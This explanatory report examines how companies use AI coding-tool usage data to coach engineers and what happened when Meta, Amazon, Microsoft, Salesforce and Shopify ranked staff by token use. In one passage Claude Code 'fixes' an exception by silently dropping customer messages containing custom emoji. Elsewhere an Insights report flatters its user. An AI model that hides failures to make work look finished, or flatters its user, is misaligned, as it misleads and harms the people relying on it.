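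DX's general advice is more cautious than UKG's practice of showing managers a dot for each person. Its *How to introduce AI impact metrics into an engineering organization* recommends focusing on team-level figures and using metrics to improve the system, without scrutinising developers' daily habits. Newton's answer to worries about surveillance is to tell people clearly what the dashboard is for, because engineers who expect rewards or punishments will game the numbers.

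UKG deliberately avoids making spending the focus. Daily budget controls flag sudden spikes, but the company has not settled on a reasonable amount per engineer, because some teams run agents overnight across a whole codebase and others use AI to finish one feature. A reader commented under the newsletter that this would be harder in a consultancy, where AI costs are either billed to the client or taken out of the project's profit. A coaching conversation there could easily turn into a discussion of costs.

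### Learning from heavy users

Many managers use the data to find an engineer who already works well with AI and have that person show colleagues how. Matt Fisher, a vice president at the video company Vimeo, says in LeadDev's *AI coding trackers are here. Proceed with caution* (2025) that this has been extremely effective, because the advice comes from someone who is familiar with their colleagues' work and whom those colleagues know and trust. A demonstration can teach things that are hard to learn from a manual, such as which tasks to give the agent and when to interrupt it.

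Managers who choose teachers by usage may pick the wrong people. The documentation for Hivel, an analytics platform, defines "power users" as the top 25 percent by token use, so a quarter of users will always qualify, even if everyone uses the tool badly. Marta and Owen, who used the same number of tokens with very different results, would be equally likely to qualify. Shopify similarly picks its top spenders for check-ins. Before asking a heavy user to teach, a manager could watch them work or look at what they shipped.

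Managers can also use the data to start a conversation without teaching anything. Todd Willms, a director of engineering at Bynder, which makes software for managing digital files, told LeadDev about a senior developer who refused to use any AI tools. The developer changed their mind after trying a new capability that went beyond coding, and their usage went from zero to "power user". Willms noticed this on the dashboard, and the two of them discussed which tasks the tool was good for. Bynder had made the tool available without requiring anyone to use it, and its developers can see their own figures.

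Simon Lau, an engineering manager at ChargeLab, which makes software for charging electric vehicles, could not see each engineer's usage figures, so Lau asked the engineers to report their own. Lau used those figures to set a goal of 6,000 accepted suggestions in a quarter, which the team reached. Fisher and Willms were not comfortable setting goals from such figures, because usage does not show whether the code was good.

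### Reports that only the engineer sees

Some engineers would rather find their bad habits in private. Claude Code's /insights command analyses the past 30 days of a person's own sessions and saves a report as a web page on their computer. The report suggests additions to CLAUDE.md, a text file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it works on a project. SSW, a software consultancy, finds these suggestions among the most useful parts of the report.

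*What I Got Out of Claude Code Insights (Without Rebuilding My Workflow)* describes how an engineer at the software company Atomic Object acted on such a report. In about fifteen minutes, the engineer added a handful of lines to Claude's standing instructions. They tell Claude to keep its changes small, leave neighbouring code alone, match each file's conventions, run the checks before claiming to be finished, and report the real numbers. The engineer ignored the report's more ambitious suggestions, such as running several agents at once, and preferred changes that needed making only once.

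One user's published report, *Claude Code Insights*, covers 671 messages in 74 sessions from March 2026. Under "What's hindering you", it says that Claude "consistently over-builds from casual remarks", such as by turning a passing reference into a framework. The user could act on that immediately by stating which remarks are not requests. The praise is less reliable. Claude calls the user's habit of writing handoff notes "a skill most users never develop", but the report is based only on that user's sessions, so this looks like flattery.

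Anthropic has also released a reflection report that is not specific to coding. It summarises how a person works with Claude, including how well they judge its output, and suggests changes, such as setting up a project so they don't have to explain the background each time. The report excludes incognito chats and conversations connected to health tools.

Private reports can still end up in an appraisal. A plugin in Anthropic's directory produces a personal report of what an engineer shipped with Claude Code, and its description suggests using the report to justify usage to a manager or in a self-review. The report stays on the engineer's computer, and only counts and project names leave the computer while Claude writes the text. The engineer decides whether to show the report to anyone, but has less freedom to refuse if colleagues have already handed in theirs.

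### Going through a session together

In a joint review, an engineer and a colleague or manager go through one recorded session from the first instruction to the finished change. They can see where the agent misunderstood, how long the engineer took to notice, and how the engineer corrected it.

Managers need more than prompt logs to coach developers, though. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) argues that a prompt shows what a developer asked for, but not what they did with the result or whether they understand it. Working code doesn't prove that they understand it either. The study therefore combines the prompts with video of what developers did and their explanations afterwards, and scores their understanding of the process separately from their understanding of the solution.

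A coach can do a simpler version of this in half an hour. They read the prompts with the engineer, ask what the engineer checked before accepting the code, and have the engineer explain the change as they would to a reviewer. It makes sense to let the engineer choose the session, because people also say personal things to an AI. Somebody also has to make time for these conversations. Honeycomb's *How I Support Humans in the AI Era* (2026) is a remote engineering manager's account of setting aside time for the team to discuss AI instead of writing a new policy.

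A real case shows what a joint review could catch. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, had some interns resolving errors in its application. In DX's *Doubling the productivity of your engineering team using AI*, the Intercom engineer Brian Scanlan recalls that they gave Claude Code roughly this instruction:

> Fix this exception.

An exception is an error that interrupts a program. This one occurred when a message from the chat service Discord contained a custom emoji. Claude Code stopped the error by dropping every message with a custom emoji, so customers' messages disappeared.

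On a usage dashboard, this session would probably look excellent, with one short message, few tokens and an accepted edit. A coach who went through it with the interns could help them write something more like this invented version:

> Discord messages that contain a custom emoji crash the importer. The error log is attached. Find the cause and explain it to me before you change anything. Every message must still reach the support inbox, with the emoji replaced by its name. Do not hide the error. Keep the change small and match the existing code style. Add a test that uses the message in the log, run all the importer's tests and tell me the results. If the fix needs changes outside the importer, stop and ask.

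The improved instruction gives the agent the evidence it needs and describes the result users should see. The request for a small change and a test run is the same kind of rule the Atomic Object engineer adopted. The last sentence specifies when the agent should stop. OpenAI's *How to manage AI investments in the agentic era* (2026) recommends such stopping points, along with clear instructions and reusable context, to reduce loops and wasted spending.

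The most important sentence in the request is the one about every message reaching the inbox, and an engineer has to know that a support product must not lose messages to write it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often. People in other major occupations succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did. These findings are correlations, but they suggest that a coach should spend at least as much time on how the product works as on how to phrase a request. An engineer who lacks that knowledge can still ask the agent to explain the cause and list possible fixes before it changes anything.

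### Turning one person's lesson into a shared skill

If ten engineers make the same mistake, a company can often fix it faster by writing the lesson down as a skill than by coaching each of them. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent loads when it needs them. Intercom had more than 300 skills in April 2026, according to Aviator's *How Intercom Built a Claude Code Platform for 400 Engineers* (2026). One of them guides Claude through finding out why an automated test fails only some of the time, and forbids it to skip the test instead of fixing the problem.

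Engineers can benefit from a skill they have never heard of. When Scanlan joined the response to a possible data leak, the only instruction Scanlan gave Claude was to look at the discussion channel. Claude found a skill that a colleague had written from the company's security policies, checked the exposed files and reported what had happened and what to do next. Scanlan estimates this saved 20 to 30 minutes of dull checking.

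In a post about its setup, Intercom describes how a smaller AI model analyses the whole transcript of everyone's sessions when they end, looking for a missing skill, a missing tool, a repeated failure or wrong information. The model then posts any problem it finds in the company's chat, with a link to a ready-written request for a fix. This often leads to a change in the tools, so the engineer may not have to learn anything.

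ZenML's *2x Engineering Throughput Through AI-First Development Platform* (2026), a summary of an interview with Scanlan, reports that engineers also get feedback on their own AI use, including their usage percentile, how effective their sessions were, and comments on particular habits. One developer learned that they had repeatedly tried to make Claude use a Google integration in a way that did not work. This is the most specific feedback in any of these accounts, and it requires an employer to collect far more than a usage count.

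Intercom's post calls the system "privacy-first" because its event records leave out prompts and messages. But the company separately stores the full transcript of every session, replacing the username with a hash, a fixed string of characters calculated from the name. This gives weak protection, because anyone with the list of usernames can calculate the hashes and match them, unless the company adds a secret value, which the post does not mention. The data is better described as pseudonymised than anonymous, and Intercom needs some way to link sessions to people to give them personal feedback.

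Lenny's Newsletter's *This week on How I AI*, which summarises the same interview, says that Intercom's dashboards, including the ones that compare engineers with their peers, are not surveillance. But Scanlan says that an Intercom engineer who does not use agents is "not meeting expectations", and calls this the stick. The company also offers incentives, including bonuses, public praise, hackathons, training days and a full-time support team made up of some of its most senior people. Scanlan justifies the pressure by saying that voluntary use had spread very unevenly. Engineers there may well find the feedback useful, but they cannot safely ignore it.

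Newton and Scanlan both describe programmes they helped run, and neither quotes an engineer who disliked being coached. Their accounts therefore don't show how many engineers resented the attention or politely put up with it.

Anthropic sells a version of this analysis that covers a team and hides names by default. According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, Claude reads a sample of a team's transcripts from up to 28 days, lists obstacles, and suggests repeated tasks that the team could turn into skills. Engineers might avoid some of the obstacles, such as output that did not match the request and loops of rework, by giving clearer instructions. Only an administrator can fix others, such as sign-in problems and missing connections to other software.

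Smart reports are a beta feature for Enterprise customers that each company has to switch on. A company can allow viewers to reveal who ran a session, and Anthropic logs each reveal. Claude does not summarize sessions about sensitive subjects such as health, union activity or complaints of harassment. Anthropic says customers should not use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions. On a small team, though, a manager may be able to guess whose session it was from a one-paragraph summary and a date.

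### What vendors suggest for groups that lag

Vendors also advise administrators about whole groups, mostly on how to get people to use the product more. GitHub pairs signals with suggested actions in its documentation on the adoption phases. For example, if people are moving from code completion towards agents, it advises administrators to continue their existing training and support. In August 2026 GitHub added a comparison of spending and output for early-phase and agent-first developers, and suggested aiming training at the phases with "the most headroom left" (GitHub's *Copilot impact dashboard adds a return on investment section* (2026)).

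This assumes that people in an early phase would gain by moving to a later one. The Microsoft study casts doubt on this, because moderate use was associated with almost the same gain as heavy use. Errors in the counts can also mislead administrators. Until the August update, GitHub's dashboard counted only people who were active on the last day of the reporting period, so a report that ended on a weekend could show far fewer people in each phase than there really were.

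Anthropic suggests training in prompting for organisations whose acceptance rate is lower than expected. That is reasonable if people are rejecting bad suggestions that came from vague requests. But the rate can also be low because engineers are careful or because the AI handles the codebase badly, and training would not help in either case. Anthropic's advice to treat a dip in usage as a possible sign of friction is more useful, because it prompts administrators to look for the obstacle first.

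OpenAI suggests that administrators look at figures by team and user to see where demand is growing and "who may need more support", and to help decide where to "invest, coach, or set limits". An engineer with a high bill could therefore get a training session or a spending cap, depending on how an administrator reads the figures.

Low use may also mean that the company bought the wrong tool. In a LeadDev survey of nearly 600 people, reported in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (Kapani, 2026), 78 percent said their company had adopted Claude Code, but only 50 percent named it as the tool with the most active use. The article treats this as a gap between buying and daily use, but the two figures aren't really comparable, since a company can adopt several tools and people presumably had to name one as the most used. Dan Moore, a director at the software company FusionAuth,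 still has a good suggestion in the article, which is to ask why engineers who avoid an approved tool went looking for something better.

Engineers may also have little to gain from faster coding. Rebecca Murphey of Swarmia, which sells engineering analytics, told Kapani that the delays she tends to see come from waiting for tests to finish or for a release that is two or three days away. If a whole team's throughput is flat, its manager should check for such delays before booking a prompting course.

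## Does coaching based on usage data improve engineers' work?

UKG's results don't show how many of its engineers would have started using AI more without a manager's questions, because it described no comparison group. To find out whether coaching improves engineers' work, a company would have to coach a randomly chosen group from their usage data for a few months, then compare their later work with that of engineers it hadn't coached. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial. The nearest evidence comes from trials of AI training, research on feedback in other jobs, and experiments on what programmers learn while an AI writes their code.

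### Trials of training in AI tools

Most large trials have tested access to AI rather than help in using it. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) summarises three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which access to a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 percent on average. Less experienced developers gained more. Coaching is for people who already have the tool, so a useful test would compare users who get help with users who don't.

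Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, made this kind of comparison with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, the AI tool used in the study. One group got ordinary training in Copilot's features and writing prompts. The other learned to treat the AI as a "thought partner", to brief it as they would a smart intern, and to improve its answers over several rounds. Each person then wrote a response to employees' and customers' likely worries about AI at Gap, and an AI model graded it out of 20.

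The group with the "thought partner" training averaged 18.1 and the other group 17.3, a difference that chance could easily explain. About two thirds of all the documents got full marks, so the scale had little room to show an improvement. In the "thought partner" group, 77 percent got full marks, against 62 percent in the other, but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing how the scores bunched at the top. More than half of the "thought partner" group handed in nothing, against 37 percent of the other group, and the two groups trained at different times of day. The trial therefore provides little evidence either way about whether better training in prompting produces better work.

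An earlier exercise on the same day had a clearer result. Pairs of employees wrote a plan for using AI in their department. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The researchers told the other half to meet by video, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. The pairs given this workflow averaged 10.7 points out of 22, against 15.6 for the others, and 27 percent of them produced no document, against 4 percent. Some never managed to connect. The AI grader favoured longer documents, which accounts for about a third of the gap in scores, but the rest is large. A coach who makes everyone copy one successful colleague's workflow could easily do harm.

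*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) is the best-known warning about training in prompting. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short training in prompting. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, the consultants with AI completed about 12 percent more, worked faster and produced better answers.

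The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and the spreadsheet figures would mislead anyone who didn't also read the interview notes carefully. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those with GPT-4 and the training. The training may have made people more confident in the tool without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

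GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably solve that brand problem. But the general difficulty remains, because the tasks that AI gets wrong keep changing and its wrong answers still look good. The Intercom interns whose agent dropped customers' messages had the same difficulty with a much newer tool.

More use is not reliably better either. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) reports on controlled sessions in which professional developers at a firm finished tasks faster and felt less strain when they made moderate use of either Copilot's code suggestions or its chat. Heavy use, or using both together, reduced the benefit. The Microsoft study also found little gain beyond moderate use.

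*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) defines skill with AI to include both writing precise, goal-oriented prompts and checking the output. Usage data mostly capture prompting, so a coach who works only from the data will tend to focus on it.

Two larger trials are under way at banks. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) describes a plan to divide about 10,000 employees of one of Europe's largest banks into four equal groups, which get short AI training, emails encouraging AI use, both, or neither. The training and emails ran from mid-May to mid-June 2026, and the researchers do not seem to have published results yet. Their main measure is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, and three of the investigators work at OpenAI. A positive result would show that a bank can get reluctant staff to use AI more, but not that their work improves.

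The second trial comes closer to coaching. A bank will give 40 of its branches an AI tool and training, according to *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record trials in advance. Some branches will also get a designated colleague, chosen for being helpful and good with technology, who helps others use the tool and passes on what works. The researchers will measure how well staff use the tool as well as how much, but the trial runs until the end of 2027.

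### What feedback does to performance

Coaching based on usage data is a form of feedback, which psychologists have studied for most of a century. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 results from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who received it did better than about 66 percent of people who did not. But in more than a third of the cases, performance got worse.

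Kluger and DeNisi found no difference in effectiveness, on average, between telling people that they had failed and telling them that they had succeeded. They explain the effects of feedback by where it directs attention, which can be to the details of the task, to the gap between the person's result and a goal, or to the person's idea of themselves. Feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task towards the self, because people start to think about how they look or whether they are any good. In their data, feedback that included the correct solution worked better than feedback without it, and praise worked less well than most other feedback.

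Suppose an engineer called Nadia opens her dashboard and reads, "You are in the 31st percentile for AI use." The figure is mainly a ranking against her colleagues, and she can't learn from it what to change in her work. Somebody will always be at the 31st percentile, however well the whole team works. Nadia may worry about her reputation or start sending the agent more messages.

Suppose she instead reads, "On Tuesday the agent ran the same failing test eight times. Next time, stop it after the second failure and paste in the error log." She knows what happened and what to try. She may still feel embarrassed, but most of the message is about the task. Intercom gives its engineers both kinds of feedback but has published no evidence on whether they help equally. According to Kluger and DeNisi's account, the percentile is the riskier kind.

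The theory was preliminary, and the studies ranged from laboratory puzzles to factory work. Most were done before software teams used dashboards. The theory gives reason to expect that a score alone will often fail, but it can't reliably predict how often.

In a later experiment, reported in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a large financial services company randomly assigned 265 employees to receive feedback from an AI system or from human managers. The company also randomised what it told them about the source, so some employees who got AI feedback were told it came from a manager, and some who got a manager's feedback were told it came from AI. This design separates the quality of the feedback from people's reactions to where they think it came from.

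Employees who received AI feedback performed 12.9 percent better than those who received feedback from a manager. The AI system found more mistakes and recommended more corrections for each one. Regardless of the feedback's actual source, employees who were told it came from AI performed 5.4 percent worse than those who were told it came from a manager. They trusted the feedback less and worried more that the company would replace them. AI feedback still led to better performance than a manager's feedback when employees knew it came from AI, and people who had been at the company longer reacted less badly to being told.

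Employees have a right to know that a machine is assessing them, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, even if a company could take this finding as a reason to hide the source. They recommend explaining what the system is for and what it covers, and they suggest that human managers give new staff feedback. Engineers who already work with AI all day may mind AI feedback less than financial services staff did in 2021. But the staff in the experiment had structured jobs in which mistakes were fairly easy to identify, and it is much harder to say what an engineer did wrong in a three-hour session on an obscure bug. The AI system also gave staff corrections to their work, so the 12.9 percent gain is not evidence that showing engineers token counts would help.

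### Developers who track their own work

Some engineers can look at their data without a manager. Before coding agents existed, the software researcher André Meyer and colleagues studied what developers do with data about their own work. For *Design Recommendations for Self-Monitoring in the Workplace* (2017), they surveyed 413 people and built a tool that recorded how developers spent their time at the computer. Forty-three software professionals used it for three weeks. The tool also occasionally asked them how productive they felt, which helped make them more aware of their work. The researchers concluded that awareness was probably not enough to change habits, and that developers would need concrete suggestions and some comparison with co-workers.

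The developers' support for comparisons seems to conflict with Kluger and DeNisi's theory. It may matter that they would be looking at the comparisons for their own purposes. An engineer who privately learns that colleagues start far more sessions might get curious, but would have more reason to feel judged if a manager were looking at the same chart.

In a second study, *Enabling Good Work Habits in Software Developers through Reflective Goal-Setting* (2019), Meyer and colleagues had 52 professional developers reflect on their work every day for two to three weeks and set goals for better habits. Most reported becoming more aware of their habits and improving them. The study had no comparison group and relied on the developers' own judgement of their improvement, which METR's trial showed can be badly wrong. Still, it suggests that regular reflection on goals developers choose themselves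 may cause some of the improvement that people credit to the data.

### Getting more done and becoming a better engineer

An engineer can get good results from an AI tool without learning much from them. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* distinguishes getting a satisfactory result from keeping command of the assumptions behind it and the ways it could fail. Usage data and merged pull requests give some evidence of results, but very little evidence of whether engineers have that command.

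In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 developers into two groups and had them learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Engineers often have to learn new libraries on the job. Both groups had 35 minutes for two tasks, but only one group could use an AI assistant, which could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

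The developers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which is probably how they learned. AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent several minutes writing a single question to the assistant. But all 26 developers with AI finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time.

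The researchers watched the screen recordings and found six ways of working with the assistant.

| What the developer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI fix or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
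| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so those who scored higher may already have been better learners. Still, the table shows that a count of messages can badly mislead a coach. The developers who sent the AI between 5 and 15 requests to fix or check their code would look highly engaged on a dashboard, but they were the slowest and learned the least. The two who learned most worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything to the AI, except that they then asked about the code. A coach could see that difference only by reading the text of the session.

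Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to reduce learning further, because engineers who use them have less need to work out what to ask. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested students' understanding when they worked with an agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

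The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent did slightly better at this, apparently because their first version was more complete, but they did worse once the researchers controlled for the quality of that version. Students who pasted in prompts and automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand less, though a dashboard would show a very high acceptance rate for them. Students still generally preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

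Both experiments lasted a couple of hours at most and used models that are now old, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Neither shows what happens to an engineer's skill over a year. Whether the lost understanding matters depends on what engineers still have to do. If agents can find and fix their own mistakes, an engineer may not need to know Trio any more than most engineers need to know how a processor works. If someone still has to notice that a plausible fix is wrong, that person needs the kind of knowledge the developers with AI failed to pick up. It's reasonable to skip the learning when writing a script to use once, but not when responsible for a payment system.

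People who work hard while using AI may keep much of the benefit when they later work without it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant, followed by a module without AI. Heavy users of the assistant did well on the first task however hard they tried, but they did substantially better on the module without AI only if they had put sustained effort into the first task. People chose how hard to work, so effort may partly reflect ability or interest, but usage alone was a poor predictor of how well they did afterwards.

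This is the main problem with coaching that aims only to increase use. The quickest way for engineers to raise their usage is to hand over more of the work, and in these experiments the people who handed over the most tended to learn the least. Their output could rise for months before anyone noticed that they were learning less. Junior engineers are most at risk because they are still learning the trade, and they often gain the most speed from AI.

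A coach can teach a different habit. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction led students in a beginners' programming course to write prompts better suited to learning. The equivalent at work might be to have the agent write the code, then ask it before merging why it chose that approach and what would break the code. The two highest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment worked this way. On a chart like UKG's, an engineer who adopted this habit would show up as spending more on tokens without merging more code, and a manager who looked only at the chart might coach them to stop.

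## What happened when companies ranked engineers by AI use?

Some companies have shown staff how their AI use compares with everyone else's. The best-known cases, at Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce and Shopify, date from 2025 and the first half of 2026. At all but Shopify, engineers told reporters that they or their colleagues had given the AI pointless work to raise their numbers. Engineers call this way of gaming the metric tokenmaxxing.

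Most of the evidence comes from engineers who spoke to journalists anonymously and from the companies' own statements. It shows that gaming happened but not how common it was. One of the few measured figures comes from a medical-device company with a monthly quota of AI queries. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classed 31 percent of the queries there as repeated or off-task.

### Rankings that employees built: Meta and Amazon

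At Meta, an employee used company data to build a ranking named Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 who used the most tokens, and gave people titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average.

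Outsiders can only guess what this cost. Munis estimates that the top user's tokens cost more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, puts the whole company's use at $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, and guesses that Meta paid $100 million or more after discounts. At Munis's rate, the company's use would cost about $300 million. The higher figures probably overstate the bill, because most of the tokens are context that is sent again, and vendors usually charge much less for those.

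A few Meta engineers, speaking anonymously, told Gergely that plenty of developers ran an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. They said that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that colleagues could see this by reading their prompts. One developer also blamed careless AI-written code for some service outages, but that is one person's impression, and rushed engineers also cause outages where there is no leaderboard.

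The Information, a technology news site, reported on Claudeonomics on 6 April 2026, and the ranking was gone within two days. Accounts of the reason differ. According to the closing notice, the ranking ended because people had shared its data outside the company. Meta said that the employee chose to take the dashboard down and that the company had not asked for this. Gergely writes that Meta abolished it after a backlash on social media, while LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) attributes the decision to Meta's concerns about rewarding token consumption over impact. The notice and Meta's statement are first-hand and consistent with each other, but the employee may have felt pressure to remove the side project without being asked, because it had just embarrassed the company.

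A long-serving engineer gave Gergely a different theory, that the ranking existed because Meta wanted the extra usage to train its own coding model. The engineer had no evidence for this, and it doesn't fit well with the fact that one employee built the ranking independently, though Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers.

Amazon's ranking, KiroRank, measured activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), heavy users earned internal badges. Amazon says a group of employees built KiroRank to show colleagues how AI could speed up their work, and that it was a beta the company never formally approved.

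Amazon also had an official target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. Developers could presumably meet the target with a little use each week, but the ranking gave them an incentive to keep increasing their use to overtake colleagues.

On 12 May 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon staff were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their token counts (summarised in Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several said they worried that managers watched the figures anyway.

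At least one employee had grounds for that worry. 404 Media, a technology news site, spoke to someone who cheated after management told them they were not using AI enough. Tech Newsday, which seems to describe the same person, says management told them this in a performance review. The employee said workers could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs, and called refining this "the most fun I've had at work".

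Amazon shut down KiroRank on 29 May, according to Lichtenberg's *‘We may be flying blind’* (2026). It told staff it was closing the ranking because AI tools were now widely used and the ranking had done its job. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected Amazon had closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste.

A senior manager's remarks support the employees' suspicion. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that people had padded their token use and pushed up costs. Treadwell credited the people behind the tool with "good intentions" and asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The announcement could also be true, since a company can get most of its staff to use AI and then find that the ranking costs more than it is worth.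 But the reports give no adoption figures from before and after KiroRank, so nobody outside Amazon can tell how much it increased AI use.

Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments". A deployment is a release of code into a live system, and according to HCAMag the measure tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. It is unclear from the reports how Amazon decides which code is useful or what it adjusts for. If the measure counts releases, engineers could raise it by splitting one release into several, as they can with pull requests. Some Amazon staff commented under the shutdown announcement that they wanted the old ranking back.

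### Microsoft and Salesforce: the fear of looking like a light user

Microsoft has had an internal token leaderboard since January 2026. Gergely noticed that some of its most senior engineers were in the top five, although people at that level had generally written little code before. Vice presidents who spend most of the day in meetings were in the top 20. Agents may have made it practical for senior people to build things again, as UKG's Newton says happened at that company. The vice presidents may also just have left agents running during their meetings.

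One Microsoft engineer admitted to Gergely that they were tokenmaxxing, but not to reach the top. The engineer was fairly new, worried about job security, and did not want to be seen as someone who "uses too little AI". They had three methods:

- They asked the AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, and waited about ten times as long for the reply.
- They had the AI build a prototype of a feature that they never meant to work on, sent a few more prompts, and threw it away.
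- They gave the agent tasks that they could have done much faster by hand, then watched it fail.

On a usage dashboard, this engineer would probably look much like Ruth, the imaginary engineer in UKG's Learning zone, who was experimenting in good faith.

An engineer at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, told Gergely that the company set a minimum for AI spending. A small display on the engineer's computer showed their spending, updated every 15 minutes, next to the minimum. When they spoke in April 2026, the minimum was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Gergely summarized the message to staff: anyone who spent less than $170 a month would be flagged.

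According to this account, Salesforce engineers drew attention if they spent too little on the two tools. The company also set monthly limits of $250 and $170 for the tools, but engineers could exceed them by pressing a button, and some departments had recently removed their limits.

A separate web page showed what any colleague had spent. The engineer said plenty of developers used it to find the average and then spent slightly more. If many people do this, the average keeps rising. Suppose each member of a team spends $200 in January, and everyone then aims to spend 5 percent more than the previous month's average. By the following January they would each be spending about $360, even if nobody had tried to top a leaderboard or found a new use for AI. The engineer also said people asked the tools to build projects unrelated to their work, just to use up tokens.

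The Salesforce account comes from one anonymous engineer, and Gergely doesn't include a reply from the company. In the same month, Salesforce introduced Agentic Work Units, which count the tasks AI completes rather than the tokens it uses. It isn't clear whether the new measure replaced the minimum spend.

### Shopify's usage dashboard

In 2025, Shopify, which provides software for online shops, built the earliest token leaderboard that Gergely knows of. In June of that year, Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, said the company celebrated the people who used the most tokens if they were doing great work with AI. He also wanted to find out why someone might spend $1,000 a month on Cursor.

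Shopify has since renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" because it didn't want people to compete for the top spot. The change was partly cosmetic, since each person's token spending still appears on the dashboard and on their internal wiki profile.

Thawar checks in with the top spenders to learn what they are doing. Gergely points out that an engineer who had been wasting tokens would find this conversation embarrassing. Shopify also has an automatic cut-off, which it calls a circuit breaker. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the company can cut their access immediately. They can renew it if they meant to spend the money. If they didn't, the cut-off has caught a "runaway agent", one that keeps working and spending when nobody wants it to. Thawar says the cut-offs have also exposed bugs in Shopify's own systems.

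Thawar has also found it more useful to compare engineers by cost per token than by total spending. Suppose one engineer uses 2 billion tokens for $1,000, and another uses 100 million for $600. The first engineer's tokens cost 50 cents per million and the second's cost $6. Shopify found that people with a higher cost per token tended to be doing in-depth work, presumably because they used stronger models or had the AI write more and reread less. This figure is harder to raise by leaving an agent running, but anyone who knew it was being tracked could raise it by picking the most expensive model for everything.

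Gergely presents Shopify as the example to follow, but the evidence for its success is a senior manager's account. The articles on Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce quote anonymous engineers, who had reason to be frank, while no Shopify engineer appears in the newsletter. Shopify also put pressure on its staff to use AI. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists its chief executive among those who mandated AI use or strongly encouraged it.

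### What a ranking can do well

The argument for ranking engineers is that it can get reluctant ones to try AI. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, found that about 30 percent of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all. In DORA's assessment of token leaderboards, *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) accepts that a leaderboard can be a fairly low-stakes way to get hesitant developers to experiment, and that a team can't benefit from AI until its members use it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people are rigid in how they work and most won't change without an incentive.

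Conaway, like the managers at Vimeo and Shopify, also sees rankings as a way to find people worth learning from. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent as much on tokens as he earned and was 5 to 10 times as productive. If that were generally true, employers would want to find such people quickly and would accept the cost. But Bosworth gave no measurement, and the Microsoft study found that heavy Copilot use brought almost no more output than moderate use.

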